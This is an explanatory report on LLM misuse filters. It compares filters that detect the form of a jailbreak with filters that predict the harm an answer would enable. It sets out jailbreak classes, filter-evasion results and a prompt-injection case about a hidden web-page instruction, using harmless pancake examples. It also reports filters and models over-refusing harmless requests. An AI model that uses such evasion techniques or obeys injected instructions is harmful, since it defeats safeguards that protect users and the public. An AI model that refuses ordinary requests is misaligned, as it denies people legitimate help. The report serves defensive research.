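# Detecting attack form versus predicting harmful consequence in misuse filtering

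## What a misuse filter decides and the two signals it can use

A misuse filter is a classifier that checks for harmful use of an AI system. It takes a user's request, the system's reply, or both as input and decides whether to let the content through or flag it. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, run these filters because some people ask for help with crimes, cyberattacks or weapons, and the models do not always refuse.

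A filter can decide whether to block a question by looking for signs that someone is trying to trick the model, such as a strange encoding or a well-known role-play script, or by estimating what a full answer would let a person do. The two methods usually agree. When they disagree, a filter that relies on signs of trickery blocks harmless questions and allows dangerous ones.

### Where the filter sits

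A model refuses a request by writing a reply that declines it, as its developers trained it to do. A misuse filter is a separate system that can block the model's reply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post on the return to service of one of the company's strongest Claude models, lists among its safeguards training the model to decline, classifiers (smaller AI systems that work during the conversation), and later analysis of patterns of misuse. OpenAI describes much the same layers for its Astra model. Because the layers are separate, a filter can stop a reply that the model should never have begun, but it can also stop one that was fine.

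A filter placed before the model receives only the request, so it has to judge an answer that has not been written yet. A filter on the reply can examine the answer itself, and an exchange classifier examines the reply together with the request that produced it. Other checks run after the conversation ends. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions and then searches an account's summaries for abuse that shows only in aggregate.

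According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Claude Fable 5, for example, runs classifiers on every request, and they can block a reply before it starts or partway through. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. By default, the blocked request then goes to a less capable model with its own safeguards. Elsewhere, a flag may lead to an extra instruction being added to the model's prompt, a warning, or the closing of the account. A wrong flag can therefore leave the user with anything from a slightly weaker answer to no access to the service.

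### The main classes of jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging a request so that a model gives help it would otherwise refuse. Researchers do not agree on how to sort them. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) assign every attack to exactly one of four families. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families, with automated attacks as an extension. In *BELLS-O*, a comparison of filters on the market, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) count thirteen techniques in three groups. Five broad classes are enough here, and a request for a pancake recipe can illustrate all of them.

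An encoding changes how a request is written without changing what it asks for. For example, a user can write the request for the pancake recipe in Morse code or in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Translating the request into a language that is rare online has a similar effect.

Role-play and fiction present a request as part of a scene between characters. For example, a user might ask the model to play a cook on a pirate ship who explains to the cabin boy how he makes his pancakes.

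A machine-optimised suffix is a string of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that an attacker adds to the end of a plain request. For example, "How do I make pancakes?" might be followed by a line of stray punctuation and broken words. A program searches for the suffix by trying changes to it and keeping those that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

Rephrasing by another model leaves no such traces. The attacker has a second language model rewrite the request, read the reply, and rewrite the request again. The pancake question might become a food historian's enquiry about breakfasts in 1950s diners. Because the result reads like ordinary prose, filters that look for odd surface features have difficulty detecting this class of attack.

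A user can split a task across several messages so that no single message asks for the whole thing. For example, a user who wants a recipe might ask about the batter in one message, the heat of the pan in another and when to flip in a third. An attacker can also split one revealing word into fragments within a single prompt.

Practised attackers combine these. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them written by experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Nineteen use ciphers to disguise the request and the reply, nine use methods such as role-play and suffixes, and some combine several strategies. A filter on the reply therefore has to deal with disguise too, because the reply may also be in cipher.

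The search that produces suffixes and machine-rewritten requests runs against one particular model, and Waibl and colleagues argue that the results are tied to that model. For these attacks, they tested only typical patterns and did not rerun the search for each target. Some suffixes carry over from one model to another, but a collection of old ones may not reliably show what a filter will face next.

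The usual explanation of why these attacks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In role-play, the familiar example, a dense set of instructions for playing a character pushes the model towards obedience and away from refusal. The second reason is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers much less ground than the enormous and varied body of text a model learns from. The model may have learned Base64 from that text without ever having seen a refusal to a request in Base64, so it follows the instruction and the safety training has no effect.

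Wei and colleagues tested the idea by removing the supposed cause. When they told GPT-4 to avoid the usual wording of a refusal, it answered requests it would normally decline. When they reversed the instructions, it answered none of them. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts they tested against the best models of early 2023. They counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy, so the figure measures how often the models failed to refuse and is little evidence of how useful the answers were.

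Recent papers still use both ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates them and examines mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model resists individually. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, sort attacks into these two categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the pair more cautiously, as a prominent hypothesis about failures that remain poorly understood.

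The two reasons probably don't apply equally to a filter. Competing objectives should affect a classifier less if it only returns a verdict, because it doesn't have to satisfy a user. Mismatched generalization applies in full. Wei and colleagues concluded that a safety mechanism needs to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because otherwise an attacker can use an ability that the model has and the mechanism lacks. For example, a small filter that cannot read Morse code cannot tell whether a message written in it is harmful. The filter can still detect that the message is in Morse code, which is much of the appeal of looking for signs of an attack.

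### Attack form and consequence

In this report, attack form means those marks, the features that identify a request as a jailbreak whatever it asks for, such as a template, an encoding, an odd suffix or a persona. Consequence means what a full answer would enable someone to do. The two vary independently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, separates the harmful outcome from the attack mechanism in this way and calls the two dimensions orthogonal, since one mechanism can serve every kind of harm and many mechanisms can serve the same harm.

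Combining the two signals, attack form and harmful consequence, gives a grid of four cells. A form detector is a filter that decides based on attack form, and a consequence predictor is one that decides based on the harm an answer would enable. The grid shows what each filter would do if it worked perfectly.

| | Harmless consequence | Harmful consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack form | A plain request for a pancake recipe. Both filters pass it. | A direct harmful request: a plain question about how to commit a serious crime. The form detector passes it; the consequence predictor flags it. |
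| Attack form present | A wrapped harmless request: the pancake recipe in Morse code, or from the pirate cook. The form detector flags it; the consequence predictor passes it. | A harmful request inside a jailbreak. Both filters flag it. |

The names describe how a filter behaves, whatever its builder intended. A filter trained to recognise harm may in practice respond to attack form, and many filters respond to both.

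Models do not refuse direct harmful requests reliably enough for a filter to catch only the disguised ones. Defenders of form detectors can reasonably point out that developers train models to refuse direct requests. But in the MLCommons benchmark, eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of harmful prompts without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one. The first figure is high partly because the testers chose prompts that at least two of twelve screening models had already answered unsafely. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) also found filters on the market that recognised known jailbreaks but missed direct harmful requests.

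The wrapped harmless request is harder to judge, because people disagree on whether flagging it is a mistake. CeSIA, the French AI safety centre behind the BELLS benchmark for filters, calls the tendency to flag such requests "adversarial sensitivity". CeSIA's *Metrics Description* lists it among the measures for cases with no consensus on the right behaviour, and excludes it from the benchmark's overall score. Hardly anyone needs a pancake recipe in Base64, and a person who sends one may well be checking whether the disguise gets through. But blocking the recipe prevents no harm in itself, and plenty of people write stories about pirate cooks for fun. The case for flagging is therefore much stronger for a rare encoding than for fiction.

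Models, like filters, can learn to respond to the form of an attack rather than the harm it could cause. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train a system to recognise the characteristics of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when its content is benign. Such a system can look safer under attack than without one. Three of the five larger models in their panel gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, but the cause is unknown. It could be that the models rejected prompts that looked like jailbreaks, that they were really robust, that they failed to understand the altered prompts, or that the automatic grading made errors.

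A filter can wrongly block a harmless request even when the request has no attack form. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake, which they call a pseudo-malicious prompt. The question doesn't resemble a jailbreak and a full answer would be harmless, so both ideal filters in the grid would pass it. A filter that has only learned to react to alarming words would block it, which is a different failure from reacting to attack form.

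Drawing the line between the columns also takes more judgement than drawing the line between the rows. BELLS has a borderline category between harmless and harmful requests. The MLCommons graders rate how far a reply enables harm on a three-level scale: no help, background or common knowledge, and specific information that materially increases a person's ability to act. The top level is close to uplift, which is how much an answer adds to what a person could do without it. A consequence predictor has to make this kind of judgement for every request, and when it runs before the model, it has to do so without seeing the reply.

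### Detection rate, false positive rate and precision

Three numbers describe how well a filter performs.

- Detection rate = harmful requests flagged ÷ all harmful requests
- False positive rate = harmless requests flagged ÷ all harmless requests
- Precision = harmful requests flagged ÷ all requests flagged

The detection rate and the false positive rate depend on which cells of the grid the test requests come from. Suppose that every harmful request in a test set is wrapped in a jailbreak and every harmless one is plain. A perfect form detector and a perfect consequence predictor would both score a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. The two filters differ only on plain harmful requests and wrapped harmless ones. CeSIA computes its false positive rate on plain harmless prompts alone, so a filter can flag every wrapped harmless request without raising that rate. In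 this report the rate covers all harmless requests, wrapped or plain.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. Suppose a filter receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and catches 95 of those 100. The base rate here, 1 in 10,000, is assumed for illustration.

| False positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
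|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 95 ÷ 595 = 16% |
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 95 ÷ 3,895 = 2.4% |

These rates are realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that 0.05% of production traffic was refused, and the earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals on sampled conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. This section uses both as false positive rates, assuming that almost all such traffic is harmless.

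So if a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in 2,000, about five in six of its flags are still wrong, because even that small fraction of harmless requests outnumbers the harmful ones. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, precision at the same two false positive rates would rise to about 66% and 20%. If only 10 were, it would fall to about 1.9% and 0.25%.

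By the same arithmetic, catching all 100 harmful requests in the original example, where the false positive rate is 0.05%, would raise precision only from 16% to 16.7%. Halving the false positive rate would raise it to about 28%. Yet a company may accept more false positives on purpose. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, and it widened this "safety margin" for Fable 5 so that fewer harmful requests would get through. A precision of 16% is tolerable if a flag sends the user to another model, but hard to justify if it closes the user's account.

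## Building a filter that detects attack form

The builder of a form detector looks for a property that jailbreaks have and ordinary requests lack, which requires no knowledge of weapons, fraud or poison. The easiest such property to measure is improbability, because a machine-optimised suffix is a string that almost nobody would write.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, score a text x of t tokens with the standard formula:

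PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

The filter computes perplexity by taking the natural logarithm of each token's probability given the tokens before it, averaging the logarithms, changing the sign, and raising e to the result. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Request | Tokens and their probabilities | Perplexity of the whole | Highest perplexity of any ten-token stretch |
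|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question about pancakes | 10 at 1/10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same question with an optimised suffix | 10 at 1/10, then 20 at 1/100,000 | about 4,600 | 100,000 |
| The pirate cook role-play | 100 at 1/15 | 15 | 15 |
| A long story with the same suffix at the end | 300 at 1/10, then 20 at 1/100,000 | about 18 | 100,000 |

In the second row, the average negative logarithm is (10 × 2.30 + 20 × 11.51) ÷ 30 = 8.44, and exp(8.44) is about 4,600. A filter with its threshold at 1,000, close to the value that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas, flags this request. It lets the role-play through because the pirate speaks ordinary English, in which each word follows naturally from the last, whether he is explaining a crime or how to make pancakes.

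In the last row, the long story dilutes the suffix until the average looks normal. A filter can avoid this by scoring short stretches separately. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested one filter that averaged over the whole prompt and another that scored stretches of ten tokens. Together, the filters caught nearly every suffix attack that the researchers had not adapted to evade them.

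Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts with optimised suffixes, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. Their best filter caught 355 of 359 such prompts in the final test but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreaks at five thresholds, and it also caught none.

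Harmless text can also be improbable. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores for very short prompts, especially those with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example: "This film is good" has a GPT-2 perplexity of 137, and doubling the final letter raises it to 1,045. Prompt length helps separate attacks from harmless prompts, because a suffix attack contains a complete request plus a long string, while many of the harmless prompts with huge scores are very short. When Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length, the F2 score, which penalises missed attacks more than false alarms, rose from 87.2% to 94.2%.

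Jain and colleagues needed almost no data to set their filter's threshold, because they used the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore passes every request in that collection. It still flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions when it scored the whole prompt and 9% when it scored stretches of ten tokens. Jain and colleagues call dropping that many untenable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences or using the flags to help find malicious users.

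An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and probable, though this was hard in 2023. When Jain and colleagues added perplexity to the attacker's search, the new suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the ten-token version, and lowering perplexity further made the attack ineffective. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that fluent suffixes can now match the perplexity of ordinary prompts. A single improbable stretch is also weak evidence of an attack, since a typo can cause one. The paper proposes keeping a running total of the model's uncertainty, which falls back after an isolated spike but keeps climbing through a suffix.

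*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's Gemini models, notes that a perplexity check may need no extra computation, because a model already computes the probabilities it uses when processing a prompt. In the paper's tests, the check worked extremely well on unreadable attack strings but poorly on readable ones.

An even simpler check can detect encoded text. The program that splits text into tokens learned its vocabulary from natural language, so it breaks a ciphered message into many short fragments. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, flag text that has few characters per token. They report near-perfect accuracy at spotting encoded text across more than 100,000 prompts, even short ones. But the filter cannot distinguish harmless from harmful content in Base64, and it may flag encoded data that a programmer pastes in for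 good reasons.

### Small classifiers trained on attacks

Handwritten jailbreaks read like ordinary prose, so a filter has to learn to recognize them from examples. The best-known filter of this kind is Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which anyone can download.

What the filter learns depends on how its labels are defined. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override the model's existing instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". Under this definition, a request for a pancake recipe that begins by telling the model to disregard its developer is malicious, while a plain question about how to commit a crime is benign. The label therefore defines attacks by their form, and it covers fewer of them than the word "jailbreak" suggests. It excludes the pirate cook prompt, which never mentions the model's instructions,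 and the food historian's question that another model has polished.

The harmless examples in the training data for Meta's filter come from the web and from ordinary prompts and instructions to language models. The attacks come from public collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Meta also added injections it had made itself and attacks its testers had used against earlier versions. Anyone building a filter from scratch would need similar data, with thousands of labelled prompts of each kind and new attacks added continually.

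A classifier trained this way can memorise its harmless examples and then treat anything unfamiliar as an attack. Meta added a penalty to the training objective to discourage this. It credits the penalty with raising the detection rate on its private test from 21.2% to 97.5%, at a 1% false positive rate. Meta also changed how the filter splits text into tokens, because attackers had been inserting spaces to break up words that signal an attack.

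Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both far smaller than the models they protect. On an A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, the larger takes 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens and the smaller takes 19.3. Neither accepts more than 512 tokens at once, so Meta's developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, advises splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. Each segment may then look harmless if an instruction is split between two of them or an attack is spread over many messages.

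These timings describe the filter alone. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak filters, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) recommend instead measuring the delay the filter adds, which is the whole system's average response time with the filter minus its average without it. They also count the extra memory at its peak.

Meta acknowledges that attackers may design prompts to get past the filter. Anyone can download it, so attackers can test prompts against it on their own computers for as long as they like. The filter may also make more errors for a company whose own prompts are full of instructions and role descriptions, and Meta recommends training it further on examples from the application itself. Another weakness of the smaller version is that its base model was trained mainly on English.

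### Matching against a store of known attacks

A builder can also store known attacks instead of training a classifier. The filter converts each stored attack and each new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The filter flags a request whose similarity to the closest stored attack exceeds a threshold. To cover a newly discovered attack, the builder adds one entry.

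In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) built such a store from 13,811 English attacks and tested it on requests in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, with a target false positive rate of at most 1%. On a collection of template-based attacks, the filter caught 78.5% to 91.9%, depending on the language, so similarity of meaning survives translation quite well. On a collection of varied harmful requests, many of which followed no template, it caught 3.3% to 6.4%.

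Even when the test prompts came from the same dataset as the stored attacks, the filter caught only 20% to 26% of the attacks. The harmless prompts in that dataset probably lie close to the attacks, since at a looser threshold the filter flagged 80% of the harmless English prompts.

A larger store doesn't solve the problem, because the filter uses the highest similarity to any stored attack, and adding entries can raise that maximum but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, each new entry can therefore only add flags, both correct and incorrect. When Alanova and colleagues used their whole store instead of a quarter of it at that looser threshold, the detection rate on English attacks rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, and the false positive rate rose from 63.2% to 80.1%. To limit false positives, the builder has to keep raising the threshold as the store grows, which loses some of the added detections.

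The GuardrailAgent system (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model's judgement to the matching. It stores about 2,400 attack prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks, and about 900 replies from successful jailbreaks. The system first compares a request with the three most similar stored prompts. If they are not close enough, a language model checks whether the request follows any strategy described in the paper summaries. A request that passes both checks goes to the protected model. Unless the model refuses, the system compares its reply with the stored replies.

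In a test of more than ten kinds of attack on ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, GuardrailAgent flagged 93.9% of the attacks at one stage or another. Llama Guard 4, a Meta filter that judges whether content is harmful, flagged 72.0%. GuardrailAgent did best where matching should work best, catching every prompt built on either of two famous personas but only about 77% of those that an attacking model had rewritten over several rounds. Its store also contained examples from some of the attack families in the test, so the overall figure partly measures how well the system recognises attacks similar to those it already holds.

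GuardrailAgent's overall false positive rate may understate its rate on role-play. It flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.6% for the first version of Prompt Guard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. ChatGPT had generated all the prompts, and only 100 of them were role-play. Chang and colleagues print two of the 16 prompts that GuardrailAgent flagged, and both are role-play. If all 16 were, the false positive rate on role-play would be 16%.

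Those two examples also show how the errors arise. One asks the model to be a software engineer who suggests a debugging exercise for interns, and the other asks it to be a guide planning a day in Rome. The closest entries in the store were a prompt for a "coding mentor" and a request for a travel plan. The parts of these entries that Chang and colleagues print look just as harmless as the requests they matched. The system had collected them automatically from a public jailbreak dataset, and nobody had checked them. It matched the requests correctly, but to entries that should not have been in the store. Any filter built from prompts gathered from the internet will include the mistakes of whoever labelled them.

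Unlike plain matching, GuardrailAgent is expensive to run. Checking a request takes 6.8 seconds on average, mostly spent waiting for an outside language model, and costs about $0.006. Checking the reply as well brings the total cost to about $0.009. Almost all harmless requests go through both checks, so a million of them would cost around $9,000.

Attackers can try to reword a prompt so that it no longer resembles the ones in the store. Chang and colleagues had a model replace words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds in each of 1,440 jailbreaks. About 16% escaped the prompt store, but only 3.3% also got past the check against the paper summaries, and 1.4% drew a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% of the unaltered prompts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the substitutions removed some of what made the jailbreaks work. That is encouraging, but swapping in synonyms is a crude method, and the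 search aimed only to escape the store. An attacker who also kept the versions that still drew a harmful answer would probably do better.

### Rapid response

A store that grows after each attack is a simple form of rapid response, the practice of accepting that new jailbreaks will appear and trying to block each one quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Rapid Response* after seeing people publicly break strong defences within hours of their release.

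1. A check on past conversations finds one in which a new jailbreak worked.
2. A language model summarises how the attack works, then writes up to 1,000 requests in the same style for many different harmful purposes.
3. The developer trains the filter further on these variants, together with harmless requests.
4. The developer resets the threshold so that the filter refuses about as many ordinary requests as before.

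Peng and colleagues tried this on six attack strategies and three models of the time, using one example of each strategy. The success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell more than 240-fold. They also tested altered versions, such as a different cipher from the one in the example, or a trick from a plain-text conversation re-encoded in Base64. The success rate of these attacks still fell more than 15-fold.

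Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the filter was trained on only the original examples, repeated to fill the training set, and about 1.3% of the time when it was trained on the full set of generated variants. The type of filter also mattered. Peng and colleagues had a language model write search patterns that match the wording of an attack. These patterns did well on fresh attacks of the same kind and much worse on altered ones, as expected of a filter that depends on exact words. A simple classifier on embeddings was also much less effective against the altered versions.

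This result is old and comes from old models, but a later test supported its central finding. Chang and colleagues started GuardrailAgent with empty stores and let it add each attack it missed in the request but caught in the reply. After about 90 attack prompts, its detection rate on requests rose from 3.3% to 80%. For attacks built on fixed templates, a few examples brought the rate close to 100%. Learning was much weaker for attacks that another model rewrites each time, because the wording of one example is a poor guide to the wording of the next.

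How quickly a filter is updated matters as much as how accurate it is. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its defences are adequate. In its example, the developer retrains against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. This is hard to test realistically, because a hired tester who finds a jailbreak that works on everything can put many prepared questions through it before the next update. A real criminal might ask only a few in that time, since the rest of the project happens away from the computer. *An Example Safety Case* suggests that when a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer should make several edited versions, give each to a different tester, and see how long each stays useful.

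Running the retrained filter takes no more compute than before. The extra work is in generating variants, retraining and, above all, finding the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that some later check can recognise a harmful reply, and GuardrailAgent relies on its own check of replies. So rapid response still requires judging consequences, but later and for fewer conversations. It also lets the first few attacks succeed. Peng and colleagues point out that this is acceptable when misuse takes many exchanges and each does little damage, but inadequate when a single answer could cause great harm.

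### How the harmless examples change the filter

A classifier learns whatever separates the two classes in its training set, and builders usually put more care into the attacks than into the negatives, the examples they label harmless. Suppose a builder collects 1,000 harmful requests inside jailbreak templates and 1,000 plain harmless questions. The rules "flag anything in a template" and "flag anything harmful" both sort all 2,000 correctly. Because these examples don't favour either rule and a template is usually much easier to recognise than a harm, the filter will probably learn to detect templates.

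Suppose we now add 500 harmless requests, such as requests for pancake recipes, wrapped in the same templates and labelled harmless. The template rule gets all of these wrong, so its accuracy falls to 2,000 out of 2,500, or 80%. The harm rule still scores 100%, so training now pushes the filter towards it.

The original rapid response method is exposed to this problem. The variants keep the style of the attack and change the harmful purpose, so style is their most obvious common feature. The negative examples came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that had been automatically filtered to remove inappropriate content. Some of those users surely asked for role-play, but few would have used a template that an attacker had only just invented. Peng and colleagues also measured wrongful refusals on WildChat, so their test would barely have penalized a filter that blocked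 every use of the new template, harmless or not.

The model that writes 1,000 harmful variants can also write the harmless ones needed for the repair, but adding them changes the filter's task. The filter must then judge the request inside the template, which a small classifier may not manage if the request is in cipher. A builder who wants to detect only attack form, as Meta does, should label the wrapped recipe as an attack and use direct harmful requests, labelled benign, as negatives. Without them, the filter may learn to react to alarming words, even though its label covers only attempts to override instructions.

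### The case for detecting form

Despite these weaknesses, form detection has several advantages. The first is speed. A company can run a 20-millisecond classifier or a perplexity check on every message, web page and file its model reads, which would be impractical with a system that takes seven seconds.

A form detector can also be trained without deciding what counts as harmful. To train a consequence predictor, a company has to decide which chemistry questions are dangerous and how much detail is too much, and experts disagree about both. Two people with no knowledge of chemistry can usually agree on whether a prompt tells the model to ignore its instructions. The same filter can therefore serve a bank, a school and a game studio that have different rules about content.

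The filter also doesn't have to catch everything, because an attack has to get past both the filter and the model's own refusals. A disguise that works against one may trigger the other. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card for the first version, describes the filter as a starting point and recommends adding other protections. This argument is weakest for direct harmful requests, where the form detector doesn't help and only the model's refusals remain.

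The strongest case is prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a pancake recipe online, and the writer of one web page has hidden an instruction in it to recommend a particular brand of flour. The instruction would be an ordinary request if the user had typed it, but it is an attack here because the page's writer has no right to give the assistant orders. A consequence predictor would correctly find nothing dangerous in the instruction itself.

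A form detector can at least look for text that addresses the model in places that should contain only information. In AgentDojo, a test with simulated assistants that use tools, Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks while reducing the assistants' usefulness by 3%. But the form of a sentence does not show who wrote it, so the software around the filter must track which text came from the user and which from outside. Meta's first version had a separate label for instructions embedded in outside text. The company dropped it from the second version because the category had proved "too broad to be useful". The present label covers only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so the sentence about flour counts as benign.

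## Building a filter that predicts what an answer would enable

Anyone building a filter to catch dangerous requests in any form has to decide what counts as harmful. People use that word to describe a request's topic, such as poisoning or burglary; its purpose, which is what the person wants to do with the answer; or its uplift, which is what the answer adds to what that person could already do.

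| Request | Topic | Purpose | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog owner asks how much chocolate is dangerous for a dog | Alarming | Harmless | Small, because vets publish the answer |
| A man who says he has been trying his neighbours' doors asks what sentence burglars get | Alarming | Bad | None for burglary |
| A self-described novelist asks for a complete, working plan for a serious crime | Alarming | Unknown | Large |
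| A member of a secret weapons project asks how to repair ordinary factory equipment | Harmless | Bad | Possibly large |

A filter that judges only the topic flags the dog owner's request and allows the weapons project. A consequence predictor also has to estimate uplift, which is harder to judge than topic or purpose. The topic is in the text, and users sometimes state a purpose, truthfully or not, but uplift depends on a reply that may not exist yet and on what the user could find elsewhere.

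People disagree about harm even when they can read the finished reply. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025), three people graded 100 exchanges on five-point scales. The three harmfulness scores fell within one point of each other in only 61% of cases, compared with 89% for helpfulness, so a filter trained on such labels will reflect the graders' disagreement.

### Guards trained on a list of harm categories

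Most filters offered as harm classifiers are language models trained on a fixed list of harm categories. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's Llama Guard series, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard in this group. To build such a filter, a developer writes the list, collects requests and replies in each category, adds harmless ones, and trains a language model to classify them.

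*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Llama Guard 3's definition of violent crimes, one of the guard's 14 categories. The definition covers replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes. Enabling is a consequence, so the definition as written goes beyond the topic. But it groups replies that praise a crime with replies that explain how to commit it, and it doesn't consider whether the information is already widely available. A guard placed before the model has no reply to examine, so it judges mainly by the topic and any purpose the user states.

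Judging the topic is still better than reacting to alarming words. Cao and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 check the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The share of requests answered fell only from 93.3% to 92.5% on three collections of harmless requests that look suspicious.

Disguised requests cause more trouble for the filter. In the same experiments, Llama Guard served as both the filter and one of the graders. The filter received each reply with the disguised request, while the grader received it with the plain request behind the disguise. Going by the rates Cao and colleagues report, the filter stopped about 95% of the replies the grader labeled harmful when the disguise was a template of nested fiction, but only about 17% when another model had rewritten the request.

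The grader may be partly responsible, because rewriting a request can change its meaning, and a mild reply to the rewritten version can look worse next to the original. Either way, the verdict on a reply depended heavily on the wording of the request shown with it.

### Asking a general model

A builder with no labelled data can describe the task to a general-purpose model and use its verdict, but the model still needs a standard to apply. *LPG* (2026), a paper on guards that read policies, tested two versions of the small open model Qwen3-4B and one specialised guard, with and without a list of rules. Without the rules, the models labelled almost everything safe. Their F1 scores, which combine detection rate and precision, were between 27% and 57% with the rules and below 6% without them. The drop is partly by design, since a model can't detect breaches of rules it hasn't been given.

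A general safety instruction can also make a model too cautious. Cao and colleagues told two models from 2025 to put safety before helpfulness, then gave them rephrased harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming. GPT-4.1's share of safe replies to the attacks rose from 43% to 79%, and the share of harmless requests it answered barely changed, from 92% to 91%. DeepSeek-V3's share of safe replies rose from 35% to 80%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 93% to 81%. These models were deciding on their own replies, and a model that only returns a verdict may behave differently. Still, the prompt's effect on harmless requests differed between the two models, so a builder has to test the prompt and the model together.

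### Guards that read a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open-weight guard that labels content using a policy the developer writes in ordinary language. The guard reads the policy along with the content and reasons about them before giving a label. The developer can change what it flags by editing the policy, without retraining the guard. The policy can therefore include uplift as a criterion, for example by flagging a reply only if it gives specific steps that a general reference book would leave out.

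These guards are not sharply distinct from the category-trained ones. In *OwlSight*'s (2026) comparison, Llama Guard 4 accepts a new rule as a custom category and ShieldGemma accepts it as a guideline, while Qwen3Guard uses only its own list of categories. *RePolicy* (2026) also tests DynaGuard, which enforces user-defined policies, and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, which applies whatever criteria it is given. Constitutional classifiers fall between the two types because a written policy guides the creation of their training examples.

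It is much easier to build a guard that accepts a policy than one that follows it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 conversations written by a language model, each paired with three policies. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest stated such rules in invented vocabulary so that a guard could not rely on what it had learned in training. The guard had to name every rule that a conversation broke, and the table gives the share of conversations for which it named exactly those rules.

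| Guard and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This is stricter than a filter needs. The average conversation broke between five and seven rules, so a guard that missed one could still have blocked it for breaking another. The large improvement from checking one rule at a time suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard handles single rules better than long policies. A short policy about one kind of harm should therefore suit it better, though checking every rule separately takes more compute.

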